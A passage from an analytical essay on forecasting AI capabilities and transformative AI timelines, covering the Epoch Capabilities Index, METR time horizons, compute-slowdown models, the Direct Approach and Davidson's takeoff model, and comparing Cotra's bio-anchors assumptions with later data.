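### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon

To outlast any single set of tests, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links easy and hard benchmarks through models that took both. Ho and colleagues developed the method, which assumes that a score depends on the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty:

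**score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))**

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. The slope describes how much the questions vary in difficulty, and it is steep when most are about equally hard. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores. The search doesn't use models' release dates or compute, so any relationship between the index and compute comes from the scores.

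The formula also helps explain why progress on a single benchmark can look sudden. If a benchmark has a slope of 4, a model half a unit below its difficulty scores 12%, and one half a unit above scores 88%. In Ho and colleagues' data, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so the top score would rise from 12% to 88% in less than two years. Before that, a forecaster would have seen little change in scores. Ho and colleagues, citing Owen, note that prediction is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve.

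A single number can't fully describe a model's abilities. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and some did worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a small set of abilities instead of one and allows for differences between model families, which is more realistic but harder to chart.

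The time horizon, developed by the research organisation METR, uses units that are easier to interpret. METR finds out how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months.

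The two measures agree well. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula on about 60% of the models that had both scores and tested it on the rest:

**time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)**

It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Individual benchmarks explained a median of 62%, and a few, including SWE-bench Verified, did worse than guessing the average. So pooling helps here too. But both are measures of ability, so their agreement doesn't show that compute predicts either.

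### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to the time horizon if developers could no longer increase compute as quickly. They start by assuming that the horizon depends on effective compute:

**time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)**

F can be almost any function. They then describe efficiency with a standard model from the economics of research. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which takes compute, and new ideas may get harder to find as methods improve. After a while, efficiency in this model grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute.

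If training and experimental compute grow together, the horizon's growth depends only on their shared growth rate. The researchers observed that both OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon had grown exponentially at steady rates. Both can be true only if F is a power law, meaning that multiplying effective compute by ten always multiplies the horizon by the same factor. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of research compute, so if compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon.

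Their estimates can be used in an illustrative calculation. They put the exponent of the power law at about 0.45 and, borrowing from other work on OpenAI, take efficiency to grow about 0.95 times as fast as experimental compute on a logarithmic scale. Suppose both kinds of compute grow 4× a year:

1. Efficiency grows by 4^0.95, or about 3.7× a year.
2. Effective compute grows by 4 × 3.7, or about 15×.
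3. The horizon grows by 15^0.45, or about 3.4×, and doubles about every seven months.

If compute grows only 2× a year, half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the same calculation gives a doubling time of about 14 months.

The model leaves out researchers' labour and assumes that compute is what limits research. That rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without extra chips. A forecaster who expects this has no reason to accept the predicted delays. Adding human researchers matters less, because halving compute growth would still lower horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

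To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, where methods barely differ, models trained with more compute had longer horizons, and the results formed roughly straight lines on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, but less so after the researchers corrected for how each developer had divided compute between model size and training text. The test covered only two families, and the researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. They call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

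They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in the press, under which compute growth slows from about 2028:

| Milestone | Delay compared with extending the trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

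The harder milestones are delayed more because models reach them later, after growth has slowed. The last row allows for the flattening seen in Llama and Qwen, and it shows how much the projected dates depend on a bend in the curve that is barely visible in the data.

The forecast also takes the seven-month doubling time as given. Ho and colleagues found a frontier trend of 0.55 units a year, which implies a doubling time of about four months under their formula. Getting from three-hour tasks to a working month of about 167 hours takes nearly six doublings, or about 3.4 years if each takes seven months and two years if each takes four. At the faster rate, many of the milestones might arrive before the slowdown begins. The relationship between compute and horizon could still hold with a different constant, but a forecaster would need to know why the constant had changed.

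### GPT-5 and the missing compute

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. It hasn't published the training compute of either, but Epoch's researchers argued in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less. Anyone forecasting from training compute would have expected the smaller run to produce the weaker model. The estimates by Ho and colleagues show the reverse. The right-hand column applies their formula:

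| OpenAI model | Estimated capability | Implied 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 23 minutes |
| o1-mini, high reasoning effort | 2.16 | 30 minutes |
| o1, high reasoning effort | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 2.65 | 3 hours |

GPT-5 came out six months after GPT-4.5, but the gap in their estimated capability is about a year of normal frontier progress. Even o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, has a higher estimate than GPT-4.5.

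The wider trend looks similar. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Training compute grows about 5× a year. A forecaster who expected each 5× increase to add about 6 points, as it had for non-reasoning models, would have predicted a gain of 12 points in two years, but the actual gain was about 28.

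Forecasts based on the compute of the main training run failed. It's less clear that inputs in general failed to predict capabilities, because developers were also increasing several inputs that the compute figure doesn't count.

The most obvious is reinforcement learning, which outsiders often have to leave out of their compute totals. But if the estimate that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 already includes reinforcement learning, counting it doesn't solve the puzzle. It would only mean that compute spent on reinforcement learning raised test scores more than the same amount spent on predicting text.

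Another is inference, the computation a model does while answering, which is why the table gives a reasoning effort for some models. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that inference can make a model with modest training compute as capable as a much larger one. It cites a case from the ARC Prize puzzle tests in which compute per task rose 10,000-fold without performance levelling off. But a model of GPT-4's quality probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times more inference compute, because the methods for using it eventually stop helping and researchers have to find better ones. Training and inference FLOPs therefore can't simply be added together as if they were worth the same.

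Data quality may have mattered as much. Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that capabilities had improved over the previous year "without much training compute growth". He thinks higher-quality data probably explains this better than methods that help only at large scale. Forecasters can track how much companies spend on data, but they can't tell from spending alone how much a collection of expert-written problems will improve a model.

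Whitfill and colleagues' model fits GPT-5 better than a forecast based on single runs, because its input is all research compute, including experiments. OpenAI could use a smaller final run and still make progress if it had used more compute to find better methods. But the model predicts steady growth from steady inputs. It could explain a trend that became more than twice as fast only if research compute grew much faster after 2024 or reasoning models changed the relationship between compute and progress.

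Effective compute, which multiplies the compute a model used by the efficiency of its methods, explains GPT-5's jump in performance better than it could have forecast it. If GPT-5 used half the compute of GPT-4.5 and its methods were ten times as efficient, its effective compute was five times higher. But analysts infer the tenfold gain from the models' test scores, so the calculation would have fit any scores. To make a prediction, someone would have to estimate the efficiency gain before seeing the new model, and in 2024 nobody had enough public data on reasoning models to do that.

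### Hooker's case against compute

A year before GPT-5, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and performance was changing too quickly to rely on. She was criticizing laws that single out models by FLOP, but most of her evidence also applies to forecasting.

She first points to small models that outperform larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B also easily outperforms BLOOM 176B, with 4.5% of its parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, the best scores from models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

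Hooker gives several reasons, starting with cleaner training data. Developers also add techniques after the main training run that use little or no extra compute, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, letting it use tools and search engines, or prompting it to reason step by step. A new architecture could change the relationship between compute and capability altogether, as the Transformer did. She also thinks very large models use their extra capacity inefficiently, mostly to learn rare patterns in the data, which suggests that a better design is possible.

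She argues that scaling laws have been shown to hold only for loss, and that results on actual tasks are often inconsistent. Many published laws also rest on fewer than 100 models, because each data point is expensive, and small errors grow over long extrapolations. She later returned to this theme in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*.

Her examples are weaker evidence against the forecasters than they look. They compare models by parameter count, but training compute also depends on the amount of training text. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but if Llama-3 8B had been trained on four times as much text as Falcon, Falcon would have used less than six times as much compute. She also shows that more and more large models on the leaderboard score below the best small one. That could happen because people submitted more large models, including bad ones, and it doesn't show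 how the best large models compare with the best small ones.

Most of her examples also compare models from different years, so the gains belong in the efficiency term. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects. Compute alone can't explain that difference, but a forecaster who allowed for better software would have expected some improvement. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends using compute in regulation and calls effective compute a highly promising measure, though regulators would have to estimate efficiency, the uncertain part of that measure.

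Supporters of compute can also look at what the best models achieve, while accepting that models with similar FLOP vary widely in ability. For each test, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates a high percentile of the scores that models reached after post-training, as a function of their pre-training compute. This is closer to a ceiling than an average, so a badly trained model with 176 billion parameters does little to lower it, and Hooker's comparisons matter less. But better methods raise it, so forecasters have to keep re-estimating it.

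*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) replies more generally that compute still correlates with ability across many models and is easier to measure than the alternatives. Pooled scores support the correlation for models trained in similar ways. Ease of measurement is a weaker argument, because it has no bearing on how much a FLOP will achieve, and reasoning models showed that this can change within a year or two. Hooker was right about this, but she may have given too little weight to the fact that the biggest developers kept buying more compute and producing the most capable models.

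Hooker grants that some abilities scale predictably, and cites code generation as following a power law across ten orders of magnitude of compute. She says planning the next large training run requires only a short extrapolation, while policymakers usually want predictions several orders of magnitude ahead, where she thinks prediction is worst. Owen's average error of 6 points was for predictions one order of magnitude ahead. At 5× a year, frontier training compute grows that much in about 17 months. Sevilla's range for the compute that economically useful, autonomous AI might need spans ten orders of magnitude, so at the same growth rate it would take about 14 years to find out whether a pooled trend holds across it.

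## Can trends date transformative AI?

Suppose the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) keeps rising by 14 points a year. If transformative AI needs 20 more points, it will arrive in about 17 months. If it needs 200, it will take about 14 years. To turn a growth rate into a date, a forecaster also needs a threshold, the level of compute, automation or ability at which AI becomes transformative. Cotra set hers by comparing AI with brains and evolution, and several forecasters have since looked for thresholds tied more closely to what AI systems do.

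### From prediction error to a scientific paper

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, both then at Epoch, used scaling laws to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI. Their method, the Direct Approach, relies on the fact that a language model's loss can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict every next word a person will write. The full formula from Hoffmann and colleagues therefore includes a floor that the loss approaches as models grow. The excess above that floor measures how far the model's predictions are from the real patterns of human text.

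In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett shows how to convert this excess into a length of text. Imagine a judge who has to decide whether a person or a model wrote a passage, and who knows how likely each was to produce every token. Each token shifts the odds a little. If the excess loss is small, the shifts are small too, and the judge has to read further. A judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90% sure needs about this many:

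**tokens = 1.76 ÷ excess loss**

An ideal judge could identify a model with an excess of 0.1 after about 18 tokens. People are slower, so Barnett multiplies the number of tokens by a "human slowdown factor". His threshold is a model whose writing a trained human judge can't reliably tell from a scientist's over the length of a research paper, roughly 3,000 to 10,000 words.

The slowdown factor matters enormously. For illustration, suppose a paper is 10,000 tokens long, the best model's excess loss is 0.1, and ten times the compute cuts the excess by 29%, which is roughly what Hoffmann's law implies:

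| Human slowdown factor | Excess loss needed to pass | Increase in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0018 | 5 × 10^11 |
| 50 | 0.0088 | 10^7 |

Barnett and Besiroglu didn't measure the factor, though they described an experiment that could. Barnett suggested guessing it from Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann's team trained. Someone who trusts Chinchilla to reason coherently through a tweet but not a short blog post would choose a factor of at least 10 and less than 50. In the example, the compute estimate still varies almost 50,000-fold across that range.

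Barnett used this kind of reasoning to reach a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and a hard upper bound of about 10^40. Epoch then added projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, which gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100, according to Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*. The median is 19 years earlier than Cotra's, but the chance by 2100 is almost the same, probably because both models limit how much spending can grow and algorithms can improve.

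The method depends on the principle that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model must be as competent as the expert. The reverse doesn't hold, since a model could be far better than any scientist and still be easy to recognise. Barnett therefore treats the result as an upper bound on the compute required, and TAI could arrive well before a model's work is indistinguishable from an expert's.

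The bound fails if the principle is false. A judge who reads only the text might accept a paper with plausible results that the model invented without running an experiment. Barnett acknowledges that research involves more than writing papers. He assumes that a paper of real quality is evidence that someone carried out the other steps, but a model could predict what such papers look like without carrying out those steps.

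The floor is also an estimate. In the example, passing requires an excess of less than 0.01, so an error of 0.01 in the floor would be larger than the excess the forecaster is trying to find. When Epoch tried to replicate Hoffmann's law, it found inconsistencies in the published data, and correcting them moved the forecast date earlier. One reader also objected that if developers have already used most scientific papers, extra training text might lower the average loss without improving the model's science.

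Barnett thought the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting TAI, but that existing models were probably worse. Epoch AI likewise warns readers not to take the output of its *Direct Approach interactive model* as its researchers' overall view.

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* shows how much the date depends on the amount of compute assumed to be enough for TAI. It ran the Direct Approach model with forecasts of algorithmic progress and investment from the 2022 tournament that Hadshar had used to test Cotra's model. The model still implied TAI by 2070, although the forecasters themselves put the chance below 20%. With Cotra's anchors, the same group's predictions had given a 35% chance. The forecasters disagreed with Epoch mainly about what the compute would achieve, which better measurements of its growth would not have settled.

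### Davidson's gap between partial and full automation

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023), who also wrote the semi-informative priors report, asks how long AI would take to get from doing some of people's mental work to doing all of it. He measures the time from when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it can readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that companies would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they made this a priority.

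The effective-compute gap is how much more effective compute a developer needs to train an AI that can do all the tasks than one that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or 10,000 times as much, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. He arrived at it by weighing several loose comparisons:

| Evidence | Davidson's reasoning | Suggested gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3 used about 300 times the compute, and two more jumps like that might be enough | About 5 OOMs |
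| Brain size | A tenfold larger brain might add 120 IQ points, and a model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute | About 2 OOMs |
| Length of tasks | The hardest tasks may require training on examples that last months | More than 5 OOMs |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | AI that can take over a fifth of the work may already be close to doing all of it | Smaller |

He called the brain-size extrapolation heroic. The evidence supports a wide range better than any particular number in it, and 4 is a compromise.

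The 4 OOMs cover only the gap between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them. The model's code calculates the other milestones from that gap, so full automation needs about 6 OOMs more effective FLOP than automating the first 1% or so of tasks. In the best-guess scenario, automating the first tasks takes about 10^30 effective FLOP, 20% of tasks 10^32, half about 5 × 10^33 and all of them 10^36.

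Davidson's model sets every milestone with one formula, so raising the estimated difficulty of the hardest tasks can lower that of the easiest, even though the first change is no reason for the second. If a forecaster decides that full automation is a thousand times harder than Davidson thought and leaves the requirement for 20% automation unchanged, the formula makes the first tasks about 30 times easier. The model assumes that investors "wake up" when AI can automate 6% of tasks, and this change brings that moment forward by about two and a half years.

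Davidson then estimated how quickly developers would cross the gap. With only human investment, effective compute would grow by about half an OOM a year, so 4 OOMs would take eight years, though a more careful calculation gave 12. Letting AI help with research and production cut the estimate to about five years, because progress speeds up as AI takes over more tasks. If AI does half the tasks, people can put twice the effort into the rest, which doubles output. Very large numbers of AI workers could raise the total gain to as much as eightfold. When Davidson varied all the uncertain numbers together, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ran from about ten months to more than 12 years.

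Recent growth has been faster than he assumed. If training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year, or nearly 1.2 OOMs. Without any help from AI, closing a gap of 4 OOMs would then take about 3.4 years. A gap of 1 OOM would take about ten months, and a gap of 8 OOMs almost seven years.

Davidson's model gives a median date of 2043 for AGI. This date depends on the model's requirement for full automation, which Davidson took from Cotra's brain-based distribution. A forecaster could avoid relying on that estimate by waiting until AI can automate 20% of tasks and counting forward from there. But Davidson expected the share of tasks AI can perform to be hard to measure, so people might disagree about whether AI had reached 20%.

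### Time horizons as a finishing line

Forecasters often use METR's time horizon to set a threshold for transformative AI because it is measured in hours of skilled human work. They can say that AI will transform research once it completes month-long projects, which is easier to picture than 10^36 FLOP or a score of 200.

*AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario by Lifland and colleagues, partly relied on this method. The forecasters estimated the time horizon an AI would need to do the work of a leading AI company's best programmers, extended METR's trend to that length, and allowed for AI speeding up its own development. According to an essay by the technology writer Ramez Naam, the scenario had AI completing tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take them more than a year by the end of 2027.

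*METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, estimates that the horizon has been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and from this suggests a median of three years to AGI. At that rate, the horizon would grow 1,000-fold in three years, from tasks of a few hours to tasks of about two years. But the post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer grow as fast as it did from a small base.

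As with Cotra's anchors, the date depends less on the threshold than one might expect. These are the waiting times from a horizon of 16 hours, about the level METR reported for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026:

| Threshold (full-time work) | If the horizon doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 14 months | 2 years |
| One year | 2.3 years | 4.1 years |
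| Ten years | 3.4 years | 6 years |

The starting point is also uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of four months, that range equals 15 months of progress.

A larger problem is whether any of these thresholds corresponds to transformative AI. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark data can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. A small rise in score might reflect a large improvement in ability or almost none. Hours are a more natural unit than index points, but going from one hour to two isn't necessarily the same size of step as going from one month to two.

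The threshold also needs a success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% horizon doesn't address reliability and that METR's tasks cover only software. He also thinks tasks that take a day or two poorly represent the job of an engineer who oversees projects for months. METR wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that it was unclear how the rapid growth in capabilities corresponded to real-world impact.

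### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

In November 2026 Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared the extrapolations with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own researchers' use of AI agents. Naam estimated that the agents' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete successfully 80% of the time, was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's chart with ECI scores gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshot by a factor of more than 100. He found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied.

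Naam adjusted the success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) upwards because some tasks were ambiguous or impossible, or failed because of faulty tools. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Anyone can fit a rough curve to those four numbers. The one below assumes that the log-odds of success fall steadily each time task length doubles, and it treats the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

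| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50%, the horizon more than doubled in seven months. That is a doubling time of about five months, close to the trend on METR's benchmark. At 80%, the horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures require a long extrapolation from the two groups, and OpenAI's data on shorter tasks could change them. But Naam's finding of slow growth depends heavily on choosing 80%, and a forecaster who chose 50% could use the same data to argue that the horizon on real work is following the exponential trend.

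The curve became flatter because agents improved more on long tasks than the March pattern suggests. Failures now probably depend more on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run models. Someone who mostly delegates monitoring might find agents reliable for hours, while someone who builds those systems can't rely on them for a short job, so a single horizon doesn't describe either person's experience.

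Part of the difference in level comes from how METR and the companies count hours. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and someone who already knows the code may be much faster. Naam reports an estimate that this could account for up to a tenfold difference, which would shrink his gaps to about three or four times. At a doubling time of four months, a threefold gap closes in about six months and a 33-fold gap in about 20. Naam accepts that exponential growth closes even large gaps, so his claim about slower growth matters more than his claim about the level.

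The benchmark's tasks are also tidier than real ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of differences: software can score every task automatically, none involves working with other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes. Real assignments often lack a clear definition of success. OpenAI's data has a different limitation, because its researchers choose what to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement. If researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, the data would instead understate progress.

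METR's recent work points to faster progress, though it isn't a direct reply to Naam. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's new assessment of public models, came out the same week as his article. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Two weeks earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used data from inside the company and found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

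METR shares some of Naam's doubts. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned that Anthropic's capability index might exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also warned that growth before the speed-up might have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster.

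Analysts also disagree about what caused the speed-up. METR attributed most of it to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both explanations could be partly right, since Anthropic could increase staff, data and experiments without training larger models. Naam adds that Anthropic was catching up with the frontier for part of the period. OpenAI's own version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only about 17% faster than Epoch's 14 points for the whole frontier, so Anthropic's doubling may not be typical.

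### Diffusion and the automation of AI research

Even if benchmarks were perfect and a forecaster knew when AI could do any office job, AI would still have to change society before it counted as transformative. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the timing depends mainly on this second step. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products, and diffusion, the spread of those products through the economy. They expect diffusion to take decades because it depends on how fast people, companies and institutions can change.

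Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned factories around many small motors, reorganised the work and trained people to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because users and regulators need evidence that a system is reliable. On this view, forecasters can learn little about the date of TAI from a steep capability curve. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* similarly predicts that American companies won't hand control to AI just because a model has set a new record for autonomy.

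Those who expect a faster transformation reply that AI companies will automate their own research first. These companies write the software, own or rent the chips, and can adopt a new model the day they finish training it, so most of the usual barriers don't apply. According to METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automated AI research could compress many years of progress into months. Davidson made the milder assumption that by the time AI can automate 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it might already have automated about 40% of tasks in AI research.

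Adoption inside OpenAI has been fast. By October 2026 the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day at list prices, 62% more than a month earlier. At Anthropic, METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In it, Anthropic's AI leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year.

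Researchers use the agents heavily, but the agents' contributions are less impressive. OpenAI's staff still attributed most of the main ideas behind its latest models to people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported in September that agents rarely did high-level planning, and that tasks that are hard to automate could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time. By Davidson's arithmetic, if agents do half of the work instantly but people can't speed up the other half, research goes only twice as fast.

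METR has also compared the cost of AI research with that of human research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run to improve an already highly optimised entry. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. Agents were cheaper than people only for budgets up to about $3,300. These results come from a single contest in which most of the easy improvements had already been made, and newer models may do better.

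Full automation of AI research would produce better models sooner, but it wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because hospitals would still have to test the models and factories would still have to rebuild around them. Their opponents can answer that a sufficiently capable AI would help design the trials and the factories, and that people adopt a cheap, flexible worker faster than a new kind of motor. Nobody has seen how companies respond to AI that can do all their office work, so both sides are extrapolating from weaker systems or older technologies. Davidson's model ignores the delay between developing AI and deploying it, and his definition of "readily" allows a company one year to reorganise, whereas factories took about four decades to reorganise around electricity.

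## Forecasts from inputs compared with events

Cotra, Davidson and others predicted how fast spending would grow and how fast hardware and algorithms would improve, and we can now compare those predictions with several years of data. We cannot yet check their forecast dates for TAI because nobody has built it.

### Cotra's growth rates

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared Cotra's assumptions with Epoch's later data, using a report card on Davidson's model that John Crox published in 2025. Cotra assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6× a year, and Epoch's data gives 10.7×:

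| Growth per year | Cotra's assumption | Epoch's data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The 2.8× is 3.6 divided by 1.3. The figure 3.6 appears twice by coincidence, once as the growth Cotra expected in effective compute and once as the growth Epoch found in training compute alone.

Algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Alexander thinks Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation. They did not account for training runs getting longer, which explains some of the remaining gap.

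The simplified version of Cotra's model, in which TAI lies 11 orders of magnitude beyond the largest run of 2020, shows what each mistake cost:

| Growth rates used | Effective compute per year | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6× | 20 | 2040 |
| Epoch's for compute, Cotra's for algorithms | 4.7× | 16 | 2036 |
| Cotra's for compute, Epoch's for algorithms | 8.4× | 12 | 2032 |
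| Epoch's | 10.7× | 11 | 2031 |

Correcting the efficiency figure alone accounts for eight of the nine years. Every row uses the same requirement of 10^34 FLOP, so the table does not test whether that number is right.

Cotra deliberately assumed slower progress than her main source, Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, had measured, but this explains less than half of the missing years. With their halving time of 16 months, or about 1.7× a year, the date would still have been 2036. Her other evidence was also well short of 3× a year, which is a halving time of about seven and a half months. Hernandez and Brown also reported that software for a class of optimisation problems had halved its solving time every 13 months from 1996 to 2017, and Christiano read an older study of six fields as implying 13 to 36 months. Alexander's explanation is that measured progress differs by as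 much as tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task.

So Cotra did use a measurement, and it was a measurement of the wrong thing. In 2020 hardly anyone had measured the right one.

The 10.7× is also uncertain, because it relies on an estimate that algorithms improve 3× a year, and Ho's more recent best guess is 10×. At 10×, effective compute grows 36× a year and the gap closes in about seven years, in 2027.

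Alexander also says that Cotra's date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible, because most current forecasts run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. This compares her forecast with newer ones, which may be better informed but could be wrong in the same way or a different way.

### Was the compute requirement wrong too?

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that Alexander is too lenient on Cotra, because estimating how much compute AGI needs is the hard part and she got it seriously wrong.

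According to the essay, multiplying five guesses, each off by about a factor of two in a random direction, typically gives a result within a factor of five of the truth, because the errors partly cancel. This fails when one of the guesses has no connection with reality. The essay compares Cotra's weighted anchors to an economist whose growth forecast gives some probability to the return of Christ and some to the arrival of generous aliens. The extremes cancel and leave a forecast that looks sensible but that nobody should trust. Alexander had noted that Cotra's dates would barely have changed if she had kept only the most plausible anchor, a human brain working over hours or days. He isn't sure whether the method worked or she was lucky.

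That is a fair objection to the averaging, but the evidence doesn't show that her requirement was seriously wrong, since nobody has trained a transformative model. The requirement has been only partly tested. If the largest run of 2020 used 10^23 FLOP and effective compute has grown 10.7× a year, the largest runs passed 10^28 FLOP in 2020 terms during 2025. That is Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, and TAI did not follow. This is weak evidence against the anchor, which had a wide range around its median, and it hardly affects the rest of her distribution, because the anchor had a weight of only 5%. On the same trend, the largest runs would reach the next median, 10^31 FLOP for a brain-sized model with a short horizon, in about 2028.

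The essay and Alexander also disagree about reasoning models. The essay points out that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the one before, and that inference made up the difference. It presents this as the sort of change Yudkowsky had warned about. Alexander thinks the change is real but too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude. One reader of the essay half agreed with him, describing the gain as roughly two years of progress that developers got for almost nothing and can't easily repeat. If that's right, the gain is about half the effect of correcting training compute alone, which moves the date four years earlier in the simplified model.

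### Davidson's model with new inputs

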